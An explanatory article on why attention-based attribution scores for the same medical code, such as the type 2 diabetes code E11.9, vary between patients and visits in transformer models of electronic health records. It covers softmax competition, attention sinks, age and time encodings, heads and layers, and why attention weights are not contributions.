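# Why attention-based attributions for the same medical code differ between patients and visits

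## Medical codes, transformers and attributions

Hospitals and general practices record much of a patient's care as medical codes, which are standard labels for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and tests. In ICD-10, the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, E11.9 stands for type 2 diabetes without complications. Researchers train neural networks on long sequences of these codes to predict what will happen to a patient next, such as heart failure or a return to hospital within a month. Many of these networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer outputs a probability, which a clinician can't check on its own, so developers often add an explanation that gives every code in the record a score.

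Attribution scores for the same medical code can differ widely. For example, the same trained model might predict heart failure for two patients whose records contain E11.9, the code for type 2 diabetes. The first patient is 52, and the code appears once, at her latest visit, among a few minor complaints. The second is 78, and the code appears at a dozen of his visits, beside codes for a heart attack and chronic kidney disease. Diabetes ranks first in her explanation and near the bottom of his. This could mean that diabetes threatens her heart and barely matters to his, though that would be strange given his long-standing diabetes and damaged heart. The codes for his heart attack and kidney disease may already supply most of what E11.9 could add to the prediction. The score may also be a poor guide to what the prediction depends on. Or a second copy of the model, trained from a different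 random starting point, might have ranked diabetes first for both patients. How can we tell which explanation is right, and do any of them support a conclusion about diabetes itself?

Attribution scores also vary between one patient's visits. *Explainable AI for Infection Prevention and Control* (2025), a study from an Irish hospital, follows one patient through six admissions. Codes related to CPE, a group of gut bacteria that resist last-resort antibiotics, had raised scores during the first four, closely spaced admissions. The model processed each admission independently, so the scores changed because the admissions' records differed. The researchers warn against generalising from this patient because few people in their data carried the bacteria.

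### How a record becomes model input

A coded record is a list of dated visits, each with a set of codes. An occurrence is one appearance of a code in one visit of one patient. Each occurrence gets its own score in an explanation, so the 78-year-old has a dozen scores for E11.9.

Two models from 2020 set the pattern for putting such records into a transformer. Both borrow from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BEHRT*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2020) treated diagnoses as words, visits as sentences and the whole medical history as a document. They used British general-practice records with links to hospital data, kept the 1.6 million patients who had at least five visits, and took only diagnoses from the records. General practices and hospitals had different coding systems, so the team translated both into 301 broader disease codes, and the model receives E11.9 as the broader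 code that covers it. Because some of the original infertility codes did not specify a sex, the translation mapped them to both "male infertility" and "female infertility", which left 1,734 women with a record of male infertility.

The model receives the history as one row of tokens, the units that a transformer takes as input. A marker token opens the row, the diagnoses follow visit by visit, and another marker closes each visit. Every disease has an embedding, a list of numbers (288 of them in BEHRT) that training adjusts until diseases with similar surroundings have similar lists. BEHRT adds three more embeddings of the same length, so the input for one occurrence is a sum:

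*x* = disease + position + age + segment

Position encodes the visit's place in the history, and age is the patient's age at the visit. Segment alternates between two values from one visit to the next to mark the boundary. All diagnoses within a visit share the same position, age and segment, so the model treats a visit as an unordered set. When Li and colleagues removed parts of this input, they found that position and age improved predictions a good deal and that segment added almost nothing.

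The two patients' E11.9 codes, recorded at ages 52 and 78, share a disease embedding but differ in age and position, so the model starts from two different vectors even before other codes influence them.

*Med-BERT* (Rasmy, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) keeps the ICD-9 and ICD-10 diagnosis codes unchanged, 82,603 in all, and trains on 28.5 million patients from an American database. E11.9 therefore has its own token, separate from those of the older ICD-9 codes for diabetes. The input combines embeddings for the code, the visit and the code's rank within the visit, so two codes in the same visit are not interchangeable. It does not include age.

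Both models now look sparse, because a diabetes code without a glucose value conveys little about how well the diabetes is controlled. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, point out that models of hospital stays have to represent measured values and their timing as well as codes. Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, built one such model, BERT-LER, with about 153,500 tokens for diagnoses, drugs, procedures, vaccines, laboratory tests and demographic details. They sort each laboratory result into one of ten percentile bands, add an embedding for the band to the embedding for the test, and date every event in days since the first one. On a task about anaemia tests, the bands raised the model's area under the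 ROC curve (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) from 0.787 to 0.910.

A larger vocabulary can make attributions harder to interpret because one treatment may have several codes. BERT-LER, for example, has several codes for albuterol inhalers, a common asthma treatment, and Du and colleagues advise reading the scores for those codes together.

Attributions also depend on how much of a patient's history the model reads. BERT-LER takes at most 512 tokens or five years of data and drops the earliest events from longer records. A diabetes code from eight years ago therefore has no score, because it never enters the model. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, allowed up to 32,768 tokens in models trained on records from a Toronto children's hospital. They also compared entering a laboratory test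 and its value as one token with entering them as two. The single token gave better predictions on 73 of 74 tasks. This choice also determines whether a high glucose result has one attribution score or two.

### From tokens to a predicted risk

A transformer passes the row of vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token's vector takes in a weighted mixture of information from the tokens in the record, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. The attention weights are the shares, between 0 and 1, that the token itself and the other tokens have in this mixture. Each layer computes several such mixtures in parallel, one per attention head. BEHRT has six layers with twelve heads each.

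After the last layer, the vector at E11.9's position is a contextual representation. It represents that occurrence of the code as modified by its context, which covers the other codes in the record, their order and timing, the patient's age and the number of visits. Li and colleagues labelled the cells in their attention pictures with disease names, but wrote that a more precise label would be "diseases in their context".

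The model pools its many vectors into a single vector for the patient, and a final layer turns that vector into a probability. Med-BERT averages its outputs over all visits, because Rasmy and colleagues judged that a single summary token, as used in BERT, would lose too much of a long history. BEHRT produces 301 probabilities at once, one per disease, for the next visit or for the next six or twelve months. Rasmy and colleagues adapted Med-BERT to one outcome at a time, such as heart failure in patients with diabetes.

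Training runs in two stages. In the first, Li and colleagues hid 12% of the diagnoses, replaced another 1.5% with random ones, and trained BEHRT to recover the originals from the surrounding codes. In the second, fine-tuning, the model learns from records that include the outcome. The first stage teaches the model which codes tend to occur together. BEHRT was never given patients' sex, yet its disease embeddings clearly separated conditions specific to women from those specific to men. If a model can infer a missing diabetes code from the surrounding codes, removing the code probably changes its prediction little, and this is one way a serious diagnosis can get a low attribution score.

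### What a score can measure

An attribution is a number that a method assigns to an occurrence to express how much that occurrence mattered to one prediction. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition. For an input *x* with *d* features and a model *f*, an attribution method returns *d* numbers, where *A*ᵢ is the importance of feature *x*ᵢ to the prediction *f*(*x*). The definition doesn't specify what "importance" means, and different methods define it differently.

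A contribution is narrower than an attribution. It is the signed amount by which an occurrence raises or lowers the predicted risk under a stated method. The literature does not always distinguish the two. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2021), for example, lists "relevance" and "contribution" as other names for an attribution. The difference is substantial for attention because an attention weight is never negative, so it cannot show that a code lowered the risk.

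Two common ways to compute contributions are integrated gradients and Shapley values. Integrated gradients moves the input step by step from an empty baseline to the actual record and adds up each code's effect on the prediction. A Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when a code joins each possible combination of the other codes, and SHAP is a family of methods for approximating it. In both cases, the contributions sum to the difference between the prediction and a reference prediction. If the model predicts a risk of 0.20 for a patient and the reference is 0.05, the codes' contributions add up to 0.15. Each code's share depends partly on the reference the analyst picked.

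Terms slip easily here. *Explainable AI for Infection Prevention and Control* presents its patient's scores as "attention dynamics", although integrated gradients produced them.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model's output depends on. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) follows the language researchers Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg in distinguishing it from plausibility, the degree to which an explanation convinces a reader. An explanation that put diabetes first for the 78-year-old might well satisfy a cardiologist. If deleting every E11.9 from his record did not change the predicted risk, the explanation would be plausible but, on that evidence, unfaithful. Faithfulness comes in degrees because, as Jin and colleagues argue, an explanation that agreed with the model on all possible inputs would have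 to be at least as complex as the model.

A risk factor is a characteristic associated with a higher probability of an outcome in a defined population, after stated adjustments, perhaps for age and smoking. An attribution instead describes one model's output for one record, so the two can differ widely. Every patient in Med-BERT's heart-failure task has diabetes, so merely having it cannot help the model separate those who will develop heart failure from those who will not. A perfectly faithful attribution for diabetes could therefore be close to zero, even though diabetes is a risk factor for heart failure in the general population.

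Even so, some papers conflate the two. *Estimating 10-Year Cardiovascular Disease Risk in Primary Prevention* describes SHAP as a way for clinicians to see which "risk factors", including diabetes status, were most influential. By contrast, Du and colleagues find that BERT-LER's attributions broadly match known risk factors for worsening asthma, but warn that a laboratory test's attribution score may partly reflect where and why a doctor ordered the test.

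### Why attention became a popular explanation

Researchers introduced attention to improve the performance of neural networks. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes how they later used the attention weights as explanations, with one value for each input feature, often displayed as a heatmap. By 2019 this practice was so common in language processing that Jain and Wallace (2019) tested it in *Attention is not Explanation*.

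Attention weights appeal to medical researchers partly because they require little extra computation. The model produces them while making its prediction, whereas many alternatives have to run the model repeatedly. Fan and colleagues estimated that SHAP would need 300 hours to explain 137,778 predictions of mortality. Attention weights are also easy to display, because each code gets one number between 0 and 1 that can be used to shade a patient's record. That single number depends partly on the developer's choices. A model with six layers of twelve heads produces 72 weights for every ordered pair of tokens, and the developer has to choose among them or average them.

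Attention models have also been compared to a doctor reading a chart. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) wrote that *RETAIN*, an earlier attention model that is not a transformer and works backwards from the latest visit, "mimics how doctors attend to a patient's needs". The comparison is persuasive largely because of the word "attention". In the network, attention is a coefficient in a weighted sum, and training sets that coefficient to improve predictions, whether or not a clinician would look in the same place.

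Researchers still use attention to explain predictions. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of 62 studies, found that SHAP was the most frequent method overall and that attention was common in predictions from data over time. The review describes attention as interpretable by design, but cautions that clinicians cannot readily interpret visualizations of a transformer's attention without further processing. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), an experiment with biomedical documents, participants did not find attention weights particularly helpful for explaining the model's classifications, and their opinion varied with how the weights were displayed.

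Jin and colleagues advise against reading attention directly as an element's contribution to a medical prediction, because a model often computes attention over vectors that already combine information from several inputs. A large weight at the position of E11.9 therefore applies to all the information in that position's vector.

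## How one code receives different attention weights

The attention weight on a medical code depends not only on the code itself but also on the rest of the record, the patient's age, the visit's place in the history and the token that attends to the code. A difference in any of these other inputs can change the weight on a code such as E11.9, even when the trained model is the same.

### The self-attention calculation

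Within one attention head, the model multiplies each token's vector *x* by three matrices of learned numbers to get three new vectors:

query *q* = *W*₁*x*, key *k* = *W*₂*x*, value *v* = *W*₃*x*

The names come from database search, where a query retrieves the values whose keys match it. Here the query belongs to the token that gives attention and the key to the token that receives it. The value is the information that the receiving token adds to the mixture. To score how well token *j* matches token *i*, the model takes the dot product of *i*'s query and *j*'s key (it multiplies matching entries and adds up the results) and divides by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in a key:

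*s*ᵢⱼ = (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / √*d*

Keys in Med-BERT have 32 entries, but this example uses four. If a token's query is (2, 1, 3, 0) and the key of E11.9 is (1, 2, 0, 1), the dot product is 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 4. Dividing this by the square root of the number of entries, which is 2, gives E11.9 a score of 2.

A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total over all *n* tokens:

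*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / [exp(*s*ᵢ₁) + exp(*s*ᵢ₂) + … + exp(*s*ᵢₙ)]

Every weight is positive, and the weights that one token gives sum to 1. The head's output for token *i* is the weighted sum of all values, *a*ᵢ₁*v*₁ + … + *a*ᵢₙ*v*ₙ. The formula has no term for how dangerous a disease is. A code gets a large weight when its key matches a query better than the other keys do. Training adjusts the keys and queries only through their effect on the model's predictions.

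### Competition with the rest of the record

Because the weights sum to 1, a code's weight depends on the scores of all the other codes in the record. Suppose E11.9 scores 2 and the only other codes score 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so E11.9 receives 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665. The table adds codes to this record and keeps the score of E11.9 at 2.

| Record | Sum of exponentials | Weight of E11.9 |
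|---|---|---|
| E11.9 with codes scoring 1 and 0 | 11.11 | 0.665 |
| The same, plus one code scoring 3 | 31.19 | 0.237 |
| The same, plus twenty codes scoring 0 | 31.11 | 0.238 |

The two drops are nearly identical but have different causes. One strong competing code, perhaps for a heart attack, adds 20.09 to the sum, while twenty weak ones, perhaps for colds and sprains, add 20. The fall in the diabetes weight from 0.67 to 0.24 doesn't show which happened. The full set of weights would show this, since the heart attack would have a weight of 0.644 and each minor complaint 0.032.

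In all three records, E11.9 receives 2.72 times the weight of the code that scores 1, because the two weights within each record have the same denominator. So as long as the scores stay fixed, comparing two codes within a record is safer than comparing one code between records.

Real records differ far more in length than these toy ones. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) gives token counts for 228,508 patients in MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. The shortest record has 8 tokens, the median has 337 and the longest has 221,352. In a record of *n* tokens, the average weight a token gives is always 1/*n*, which is 0.125 in the shortest record and 0.003 in the median one. A weight of 0.05 is therefore well below average in the shortest record and about 17 times the average in the median one. Models cut off the longest records,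 but lengths still vary widely.

The number of tokens that share the attention also depends on how the developer converts the record into tokens. The format in that study splits a diagnosis code into several tokens, so the attention to one diagnosis is spread over them. It also inserts tokens for the time between events, and these take a share of the weight. *Context Clues* (2024) found that similar time tokens tended to make predictions worse.

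### Surplus attention on uninformative tokens

Attention weights must sum to 1 even when no token matches a query well. In language models, much of the surplus weight goes to tokens with almost no content, called attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of them. In LLaMA, a family of language models, the first token receives the largest weight in 98% of attention heads. In BERT, the sinks are the markers that open a text and separate its sentences. The survey counts a token as a sink only if it receives very high attention and carries little information, because a token may also receive high attention for good reason.

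A sink would distort comparisons between patients. If the three-code record above also had a marker scoring 5, the weight of E11.9 would fall from 0.665 to 0.046. If the marker's score varied from patient to patient, the weight of every medical code would vary with it. A developer can drop the marker and rescale the remaining weights, which brings E11.9 back to 0.665, but readers need to know whether the weights were rescaled.

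Health-record models use the same kinds of token. BEHRT has an opening marker and a marker after each visit, and *Foundation models for electronic health records* (2025) begins every hospital stay with the same start token. But the demonstrations Su and colleagues collect come from language and image models, and nobody appears to have published an equivalent test on a model of coded health records.

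The nearest evidence is a plot of attention among 256 events in one intensive-care patient, from *Rediscovery of CNN's Versatility for Text-based Encoding of Raw Electronic Health Records* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2023). In the model trained to reconstruct the record, most heads attended to events close by in time. In the model trained to predict outcomes, almost every event attended to the same few events, which looks like a sink. However, the researchers did not test whether those few events were uninformative, and they may have been the ones that mattered clinically. *Variationally Regularized Graph-based Representation Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2019) also found heavy concentration in one patient, where ordinary transformer attention reduced the representations of 14 codes to 3, but this doesn't establish a sink either.

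It is thus reasonable to suspect that health-record models have attention sinks, and developers could check by reporting how much attention the markers receive. But Med-BERT has no opening or separating markers, so any surplus attention would have to fall on diagnoses, where it would be hard to recognise.

### The token that gives the weight

Each head assigns a record of *n* tokens *n*² weights in a square table. Each row holds the weights one token gives, and each column holds the weights one token receives. Each row sums to 1, but a column can sum to anything between 0 and *n*, so "the attention on E11.9" has no single value until someone chooses a row or a way to combine the rows.

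In the example above, the query (2, 1, 3, 0) gave E11.9 a score of 2. In the same record, head and layer, a different token with the query (0, 1, 3, 0) would give it a score of 1. If the other two codes kept their scores of 1 and 0, the weight of E11.9 would fall from 0.665 to 0.422.

Many developers display the attention row of the token from which the model reads its prediction, but designs differ. The model in *Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden* (2026) adds the final vectors of an opening token and a token for the patient's sex, so the rows of both tokens are equally relevant. Its other tokens stand for whole visits, so individual codes get no weights of their own. *EHR2Path* (2025) compresses a hospital record into eight summary tokens. Its developers plotted the attention of each and found that different summary tokens focused on different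 parts of the same input. A laboratory result might therefore have a high weight in one row and a negligible weight in another.

Some models also restrict which codes a token can attend to. *DT-BEHRT* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups diagnoses by the 19 chapters of ICD-9, such as respiratory or circulatory disease. If a patient has enough different codes from one chapter, the model adds a token that can attend only to that chapter's diagnoses and to itself. In one example, a 59-year-old man's respiratory token gave more weight to chronic airway obstruction than to a collapsed lung. His heart disease could not affect that comparison because it belongs to another chapter. Similarly, a diabetes code would share its chapter token's attention with codes for thyroid disease and obesity, but not with a heart attack code. Diabetes might then get a high weight even in the 78-year-old from the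 opening example.

### Age, position and time

The model computes the key of E11.9 from the whole input vector, which in BEHRT is the sum of embeddings for disease, position, age and segment. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the sum of the separate products. The score in the first layer therefore splits into the same four parts, if one leaves aside a rescaling step that BERT-type models apply to the input:

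score = disease part + position part + age part + segment part

All the diagnoses in a visit share the last three parts, so for a given query, a change in age raises or lowers every score in that visit by the same amount. This changes the visit's share of the attention but not the ratio between the weights of any two diagnoses in it. Suppose E11.9 and the code scoring 1 belong to one visit, the code scoring 0 belongs to another, and a different age lowers the first visit's scores by 1. The weight of E11.9 drops from 0.665 to 0.576, but it is still 2.72 times the weight of the other code in its visit.

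Age can also affect attention weights through a second route, the query. The token that gives the attention has an age embedding too, and changing that embedding can raise one code's score and lower another's within the same visit. Both routes can contribute to the difference between the 52-year-old and the 78-year-old.

Med-BERT encodes each code's rank within the visit, so E11.9 has a different vector when it is listed first than when it is listed fifth. Rasmy and colleagues ordered the codes by their recorded priority but acknowledge that this ordering may not be reliable enough. Li, Liang and colleagues ignore the order within a visit because, they argue, it reflects coding practice more than the sequence of clinical events. If two hospitals list the same diagnoses in different orders, Med-BERT may give those diagnoses different weights for administrative reasons alone.

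Newer models often put time directly into the attention calculation. *EHRAdapt* (2026) adds a learned number to the score according to how much time separates the two events:

score = (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / √*d* + *b*

The model sorts elapsed time into 16 bands, one of them for simultaneous events, and learns a separate *b* for each band in every layer and head. The same pair of vectors can therefore get different scores depending on whether the events are a week or a year apart. BERT-LER, Du and colleagues' model with laboratory values, also uses the number of days between events to calculate attention. *PORTER* (2026) gets a similar effect by rotating queries and keys through angles that depend on the patient's age in days. It also limits attention to a window of 128 tokens in every other layer, so a diabetes code outside the window gets a weight of exactly zero in those layers, however relevant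 it is.

By contrast, the models in *Context Clues* number the tokens by their order in the record. Unless the developer adds time tokens, a ten-day gap and a ten-year gap produce the same positions. So whether the date of a diabetes diagnosis affects its attention weight depends partly on the model's design.

### Mixing in later layers

In the first layer, E11.9's key depends only on its own embeddings. The second layer computes its queries, keys and values from vectors that the first layer has mixed, so E11.9's key there also depends on the other codes in the record.

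An extra code then still adds to the softmax denominator, as in the table, but it can also change E11.9's score of 2. The ratio between two codes' weights is no longer fixed at 2.72, because the extra code may raise one code's score and lower the other's. By the sixth layer of BEHRT or Med-BERT, every vector has already been mixed five times. Whether a weight on such a vector measures the original code's contribution is a separate question.

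Rasmy and colleagues illustrate the effect of context with one patient whose record contains codes for type 2 diabetes and long-term use of insulin in each of two visits. The earlier diabetes code attends mainly to the insulin code in its own visit, while the later one attends to the insulin codes in both visits. The researchers present this as evidence that Med-BERT learns contextualized representations, and suggest that the model may have learned how visits relate in time.

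The second suggestion is plausible. Med-BERT's attention runs in both directions, so the earlier diabetes code could have attended to the later insulin code, but it mostly did not. The asymmetry must therefore come from what the model learned. It doesn't require mixing in later layers, though, because the two diabetes codes already enter the first layer with different visit embeddings.

The figure shows, for one patient, that two occurrences of the same code can attend differently within one record. It does not measure importance, because it shows the attention that the two diabetes codes give, whereas an explanation that ranks diabetes among a patient's codes depends on the attention that diabetes receives. The figure also comes from the pre-trained model, before any training on heart failure or another specific disease.

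### Repeated occurrences

The 78-year-old has a dozen occurrences of E11.9, and each one reduces the weight the others receive. Suppose each scores 2, his heart attack scores 3, and two other codes score 1 and 0. Each diabetes occurrence then receives 0.066 and the heart attack receives 0.179. The heart attack ranks first in a chart of single occurrences, but diabetes ranks first, with 0.788, in a chart that adds up the weights for each code. The 52-year-old has only one E11.9, also scoring 2, alongside codes scoring 1 and 0, so both charts show 0.665 for diabetes.

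The two charts of the older man describe the same calculation. If the twelve occurrences had identical vectors, their values would also be identical, and twelve weights of 0.066 would add the same information to the mixture as one weight of 0.788. In practice, the occurrences differ in age and position, so their scores differ. A transformer cannot distinguish identical tokens in different places without such information, so Cho and colleagues added position encodings to one of their designs.

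*Dipole* (Ma, You and colleagues, 2017) gives an early example of a repeated diagnosis with unequal weights. Its model is a recurrent network, not a transformer. It processes visits in sequence, both forward and backward in time, carrying a summary from one visit to the next, and its attention weights apply to whole visits. The team trained it on insurance claims from 22,820 Americans with diabetes, then plotted the weights it used to predict the sixth visit for each of five patients. The weights were distributed differently over the earlier visits from patient to patient.

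For the second patient, the researchers list the diagnoses as well:

| Visit | Diagnoses | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Hypertension | 0.239 |
| 3 | Lipid disorder, low blood pressure | 0.082 |
| 4 | Hypertension, need for isolation or other preventive measures | 0.303 |
| 5 | Diabetes | 0.376 |

Hypertension appears at visits 2 and 4, but the two visits have different weights. The second code at visit 4 may explain part of the difference. At visit 6, the patient had diabetes and hypertensive heart disease, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the model had learned accurate weights.

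One patient is too little evidence for that conclusion, which also depends on how the team labelled the weights. Dipole computes the four weights from its internal states at visits 1 to 4. The researchers assign each weight to the following visit because they regard the state at one visit as an estimate of the next. If each weight instead stays with the visit whose state produced it, visit 2, which has only hypertension, gets 0.082 and visit 4 gets 0.376. The diabetes visit then gets no weight, because the model uses that visit's state directly.

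A visit weight also gives little information about individual codes when the visit contains many of them. Visits in the diabetes data contain 6.35 codes on average and as many as 105. Some recurrent models therefore compute attention at two levels. *DeepMPM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) combines a weight for each hospital record with weights for the variables in it to predict deaths in intensive care. In such a model, a diagnosis's combined weight can fall because its visit receives less weight, even if its weight within the visit stays the same.

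### Heads and layers

Each head has its own query and key matrices, so it produces its own table of weights. Med-BERT has 36 tables, six in each of its six layers. In the first two layers of the pre-trained model, Rasmy and colleagues found that some heads attended only within a visit and others linked repeated appearances of the same code. Medically meaningful patterns emerged in the middle two layers, while attention in the last layers was diffuse and hard to interpret. Fine-tuning changed the patterns. In the heart-failure model, for example, attention in the second layer converged on several related codes.

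Yet researchers often display last-layer attention. *Bidirectional Representation Learning from Transformers using Multimodal Electronic Health Record Data* (2020), a study of depression prediction, shows it for two patients. In one patient, the attention weakly links joint problems to diabetes, and the researchers note that this matches a meta-analysis in which people with arthritis had 61% higher odds of diabetes. The match is weak evidence that attention reflects clinical relationships, because with so many pairs of codes, heads and layers to look through, some links are bound to match a published association. If Med-BERT's pattern holds in other models, the last layer is also a poor place to look for these relationships.

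Last-layer attention weights between two diagnoses don't affect the predicted risk if the model computes that prediction only from an opening marker. In such a model, only the marker's row of last-layer weights affects the prediction, because the weights between diagnoses contribute only to vectors that the model doesn't use afterwards.

Averaging the weights across heads avoids having to pick one head, but it hides differences between them. If one head gives E11.9 a weight of 0.90 and another gives it 0.10, the average is 0.50, the same as if both had given it 0.50. Taking the maximum would distinguish these cases, but a code could then rank first because of one unusual head.

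*Trajectory-Ordered Objectives for Self-Supervised Representation Learning of Temporal Healthcare Data Using Transformers* plots five attention heads for one patient in three heart failure prediction models that differ in their pre-training. The model pre-trained only to fill in hidden codes attended mostly to the latest codes in the record. The other two, which were also pre-trained on the order of events, spread their attention over more of the history, one in blocks of consecutive codes and the other code by code. The record is the same in all three, so these differences come from training, which needs to be tested separately as a source of variation.

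### Comparing attention links with medical expertise

Most of these examples rest on a few hand-picked patients. Leygonie, Lobry and Wendling (2025), in *Evaluating Transformers Learning by Representing Self-Attention Weights as a Graph*, tried to be more systematic. They studied a version of BEHRT that a French government statistics department had trained on national hospital data to predict which of 2,053 possible diagnoses a patient would receive at the next visit. For each of two outcomes, childbirth and hypertension, they sampled 2,000 people whose history did not yet contain the diagnosis. They analyzed only the people for whom the model ranked the right diagnosis in its top two, which left 190 in the childbirth group and 514 in the hypertension group.

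For each person, the team averaged the last layer's attention weights over the heads. They then took the median weight for each ordered pair of diagnoses across all records containing both. In the resulting graph, an arrow from diagnosis A to diagnosis B shows the median attention from A to B. To keep the graph readable, they built it around the diagnoses with the largest gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each input. They also left out pairs that appeared in fewer than five patients' histories.

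Two doctors separately marked which diagnoses had a real connection, such as a shared cause or an effect on treatment. The measure of agreement is

*E* = *w*(in) − *w*(out)

where *w*(in) is the share of the total attention weight on arrows that the doctor endorsed and *w*(out) is the share on the rest. *E* runs from −1, when the doctor endorsed none of the arrows, to 1, when the doctor endorsed all of them. A value of 0.25 means that endorsed arrows hold 62.5% of the weight.

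For childbirth, *E* was positive but no higher than 0.25 when the team included weak attention links. It reached 1 when they kept only links above 0.13 or 0.15, depending on the doctor. For hypertension, agreement fell steadily as the threshold rose. The strongest attention links were therefore the most medically sensible for childbirth but among the least sensible for hypertension, even though the model identified more of the hypertension cases. Leygonie and colleagues attribute this to the many different histories that can lead to hypertension.

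Record length may also play a part. A weight of 0.13 is about average in a record of eight tokens but very high in a record of a hundred, so a fixed threshold favours pairs that occur in short histories. If the women in the childbirth group had shorter records than the people in the hypertension group, their links would pass the threshold more easily regardless of what the model had learned. The doctors' graph records only whether two diagnoses are connected, not how strongly. *E* therefore measures whether the links look right to a doctor, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

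The median also removes the variation between patients. If the attention weight from diabetes to kidney disease is 0.02 in half the records and 0.30 in the other half, the graph shows one arrow with one value. Leygonie and colleagues plan to examine other layers, individual heads and other ways of combining records. Any of these could produce a different graph from the same model and patients.

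## From attention weight to contribution

A doctor reading an explanation usually wants to know which codes raised the patient's predicted risk, which ones lowered it, and by how much. Attention weights alone don't provide that information, but some developers have presented them as if they did.

### Attention weights as "top indicators"

In *TransformEHR*, Yang, Mitra and colleagues (2023) trained a model on the records of 6.5 million patients of the US Veterans Health Administration. The model's encoder turns up to 512 past codes into contextual representations, and its decoder generates the diagnoses of the next visit one at a time. At each step, the decoder combines the encoder's representations using cross-attention weights. To predict a single outcome, such as pancreatic cancer, they added a final layer that outputs one probability. In the caption to their model diagram, they write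 that the model's attention weights identified "top indicators for the predictions".

Du and colleagues object, without giving an argument, that this approach "does not connect features to patient outcomes". Taken literally, the objection is too strong. Cross-attention weights help determine the prediction and come from the half of the model that makes it, so they are a better choice than last-layer weights between two diagnoses. But a weight is only one factor in a long calculation, and the other factors determine whether a highly weighted code raises the predicted risk, lowers it or hardly changes it.

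### What the weight leaves out

One factor that the attention weight leaves out is the value vector. A large weight on a short value vector adds very little. In the earlier three-code record, E11.9 had a weight of 0.665 and the next code had 0.245. If their value vectors have lengths of 0.2 and 1.5, E11.9 adds a vector of length 0.13 to the mixture and the other code adds one of length 0.37, so the code with less attention contributes more.

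In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT and measured the length of each value vector after the step that returns it to the main vector. For the markers that separate paragraphs, attention weight and vector length had a correlation of −0.69. These markers received a lot of attention but added little, as expected of an attention sink. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their attention weights were no lower. If the same holds for health records, a common diagnosis such as hypertension could receive a lot of attention but contribute little. We can't tell from Wikipedia text whether it does, but developers could easily check this in their own models.

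A second omission is the residual path. Each layer adds the attention output to the vector that was already there:

new vector = old vector + attention output

The old vector is carried forward regardless of the attention weights. Med-BERT averages its final vectors, so E11.9 can affect the prediction from its own position even if every other token gives it almost no attention. In a model that predicts from an opening marker, information about diabetes has to reach the marker through attention, but it may get there via another code's vector.

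Later layers complicate this further because they attend to vectors that are already mixtures. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributes to each vector in BERT. A word's share of the vector at its own position fell with every layer, though it usually remained the largest single share. A sixth-layer attention weight on E11.9 therefore applies to a vector that probably still draws more on that diabetes code than on any other single code, but the other codes combined may contribute more. The small network that follows attention in each layer can also amplify or suppress parts of the mixture, which the attention weights don't show.

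Attention weights also don't indicate whether a code raises or lowers a prediction, since they are never negative, or which outcome the code affects. BEHRT predicts all its diseases from one set of attention weights, so the attention on E11.9 is the same in an explanation of heart failure as in one of cataracts. Only the final layer distinguishes the two. TransformEHR is a partial exception, because its decoder computes new weights for each diagnosis it generates. Within one step, though, the same weights apply to every diagnosis that could come next. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of methods for explaining image models, notes more generally that a token can receive high attention without being important for the final class.

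### Different weights with the same output

There is also a mathematical reason for caution, which is that different attention weights can produce exactly the same output. Take a head whose value vectors have a single entry, and a record of three codes with the values 1, 2 and 3. Two sets of weights give:

0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2

0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2

The middle code has the highest weight in one case and the lowest in the other. Everything the model computes after this head would be the same in both cases, including the predicted risk.

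Brunner and colleagues proved when this can happen. Let *n* be the number of tokens and *d* the number of entries in a value vector. The output of the head gives *d* equations for the *n* weights, and the requirement that the weights sum to 1 gives one more. So if

*n* > *d* + 1

there are more unknowns than equations, and infinitely many sets of weights give the same output. (Without the requirement that the weights sum to 1, *n* > *d* is enough.) The weights must also be positive, but softmax weights always are, so in general there is room to shift them slightly without breaking that rule.

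Value vectors in BERT have 64 entries, so the condition holds for sequences of 66 tokens or more. Med-BERT's keys have 32 entries, and if its values are the same size, 34 tokens are enough. BEHRT divides 288 numbers among 12 heads, which would give 24 entries per head and a threshold of 26 tokens. The median hospital record in MIMIC-IV has 337 tokens, far more than any of these thresholds.

A trained model still computes only one set of weights for a given record, so the explanation doesn't change from one run to the next. But the proof means we can't infer that the output required those weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that Brunner and colleagues analysed only the step that mixes the values. Queries and keys produce the weights, and the size of the keys limits which sets of weights are possible.

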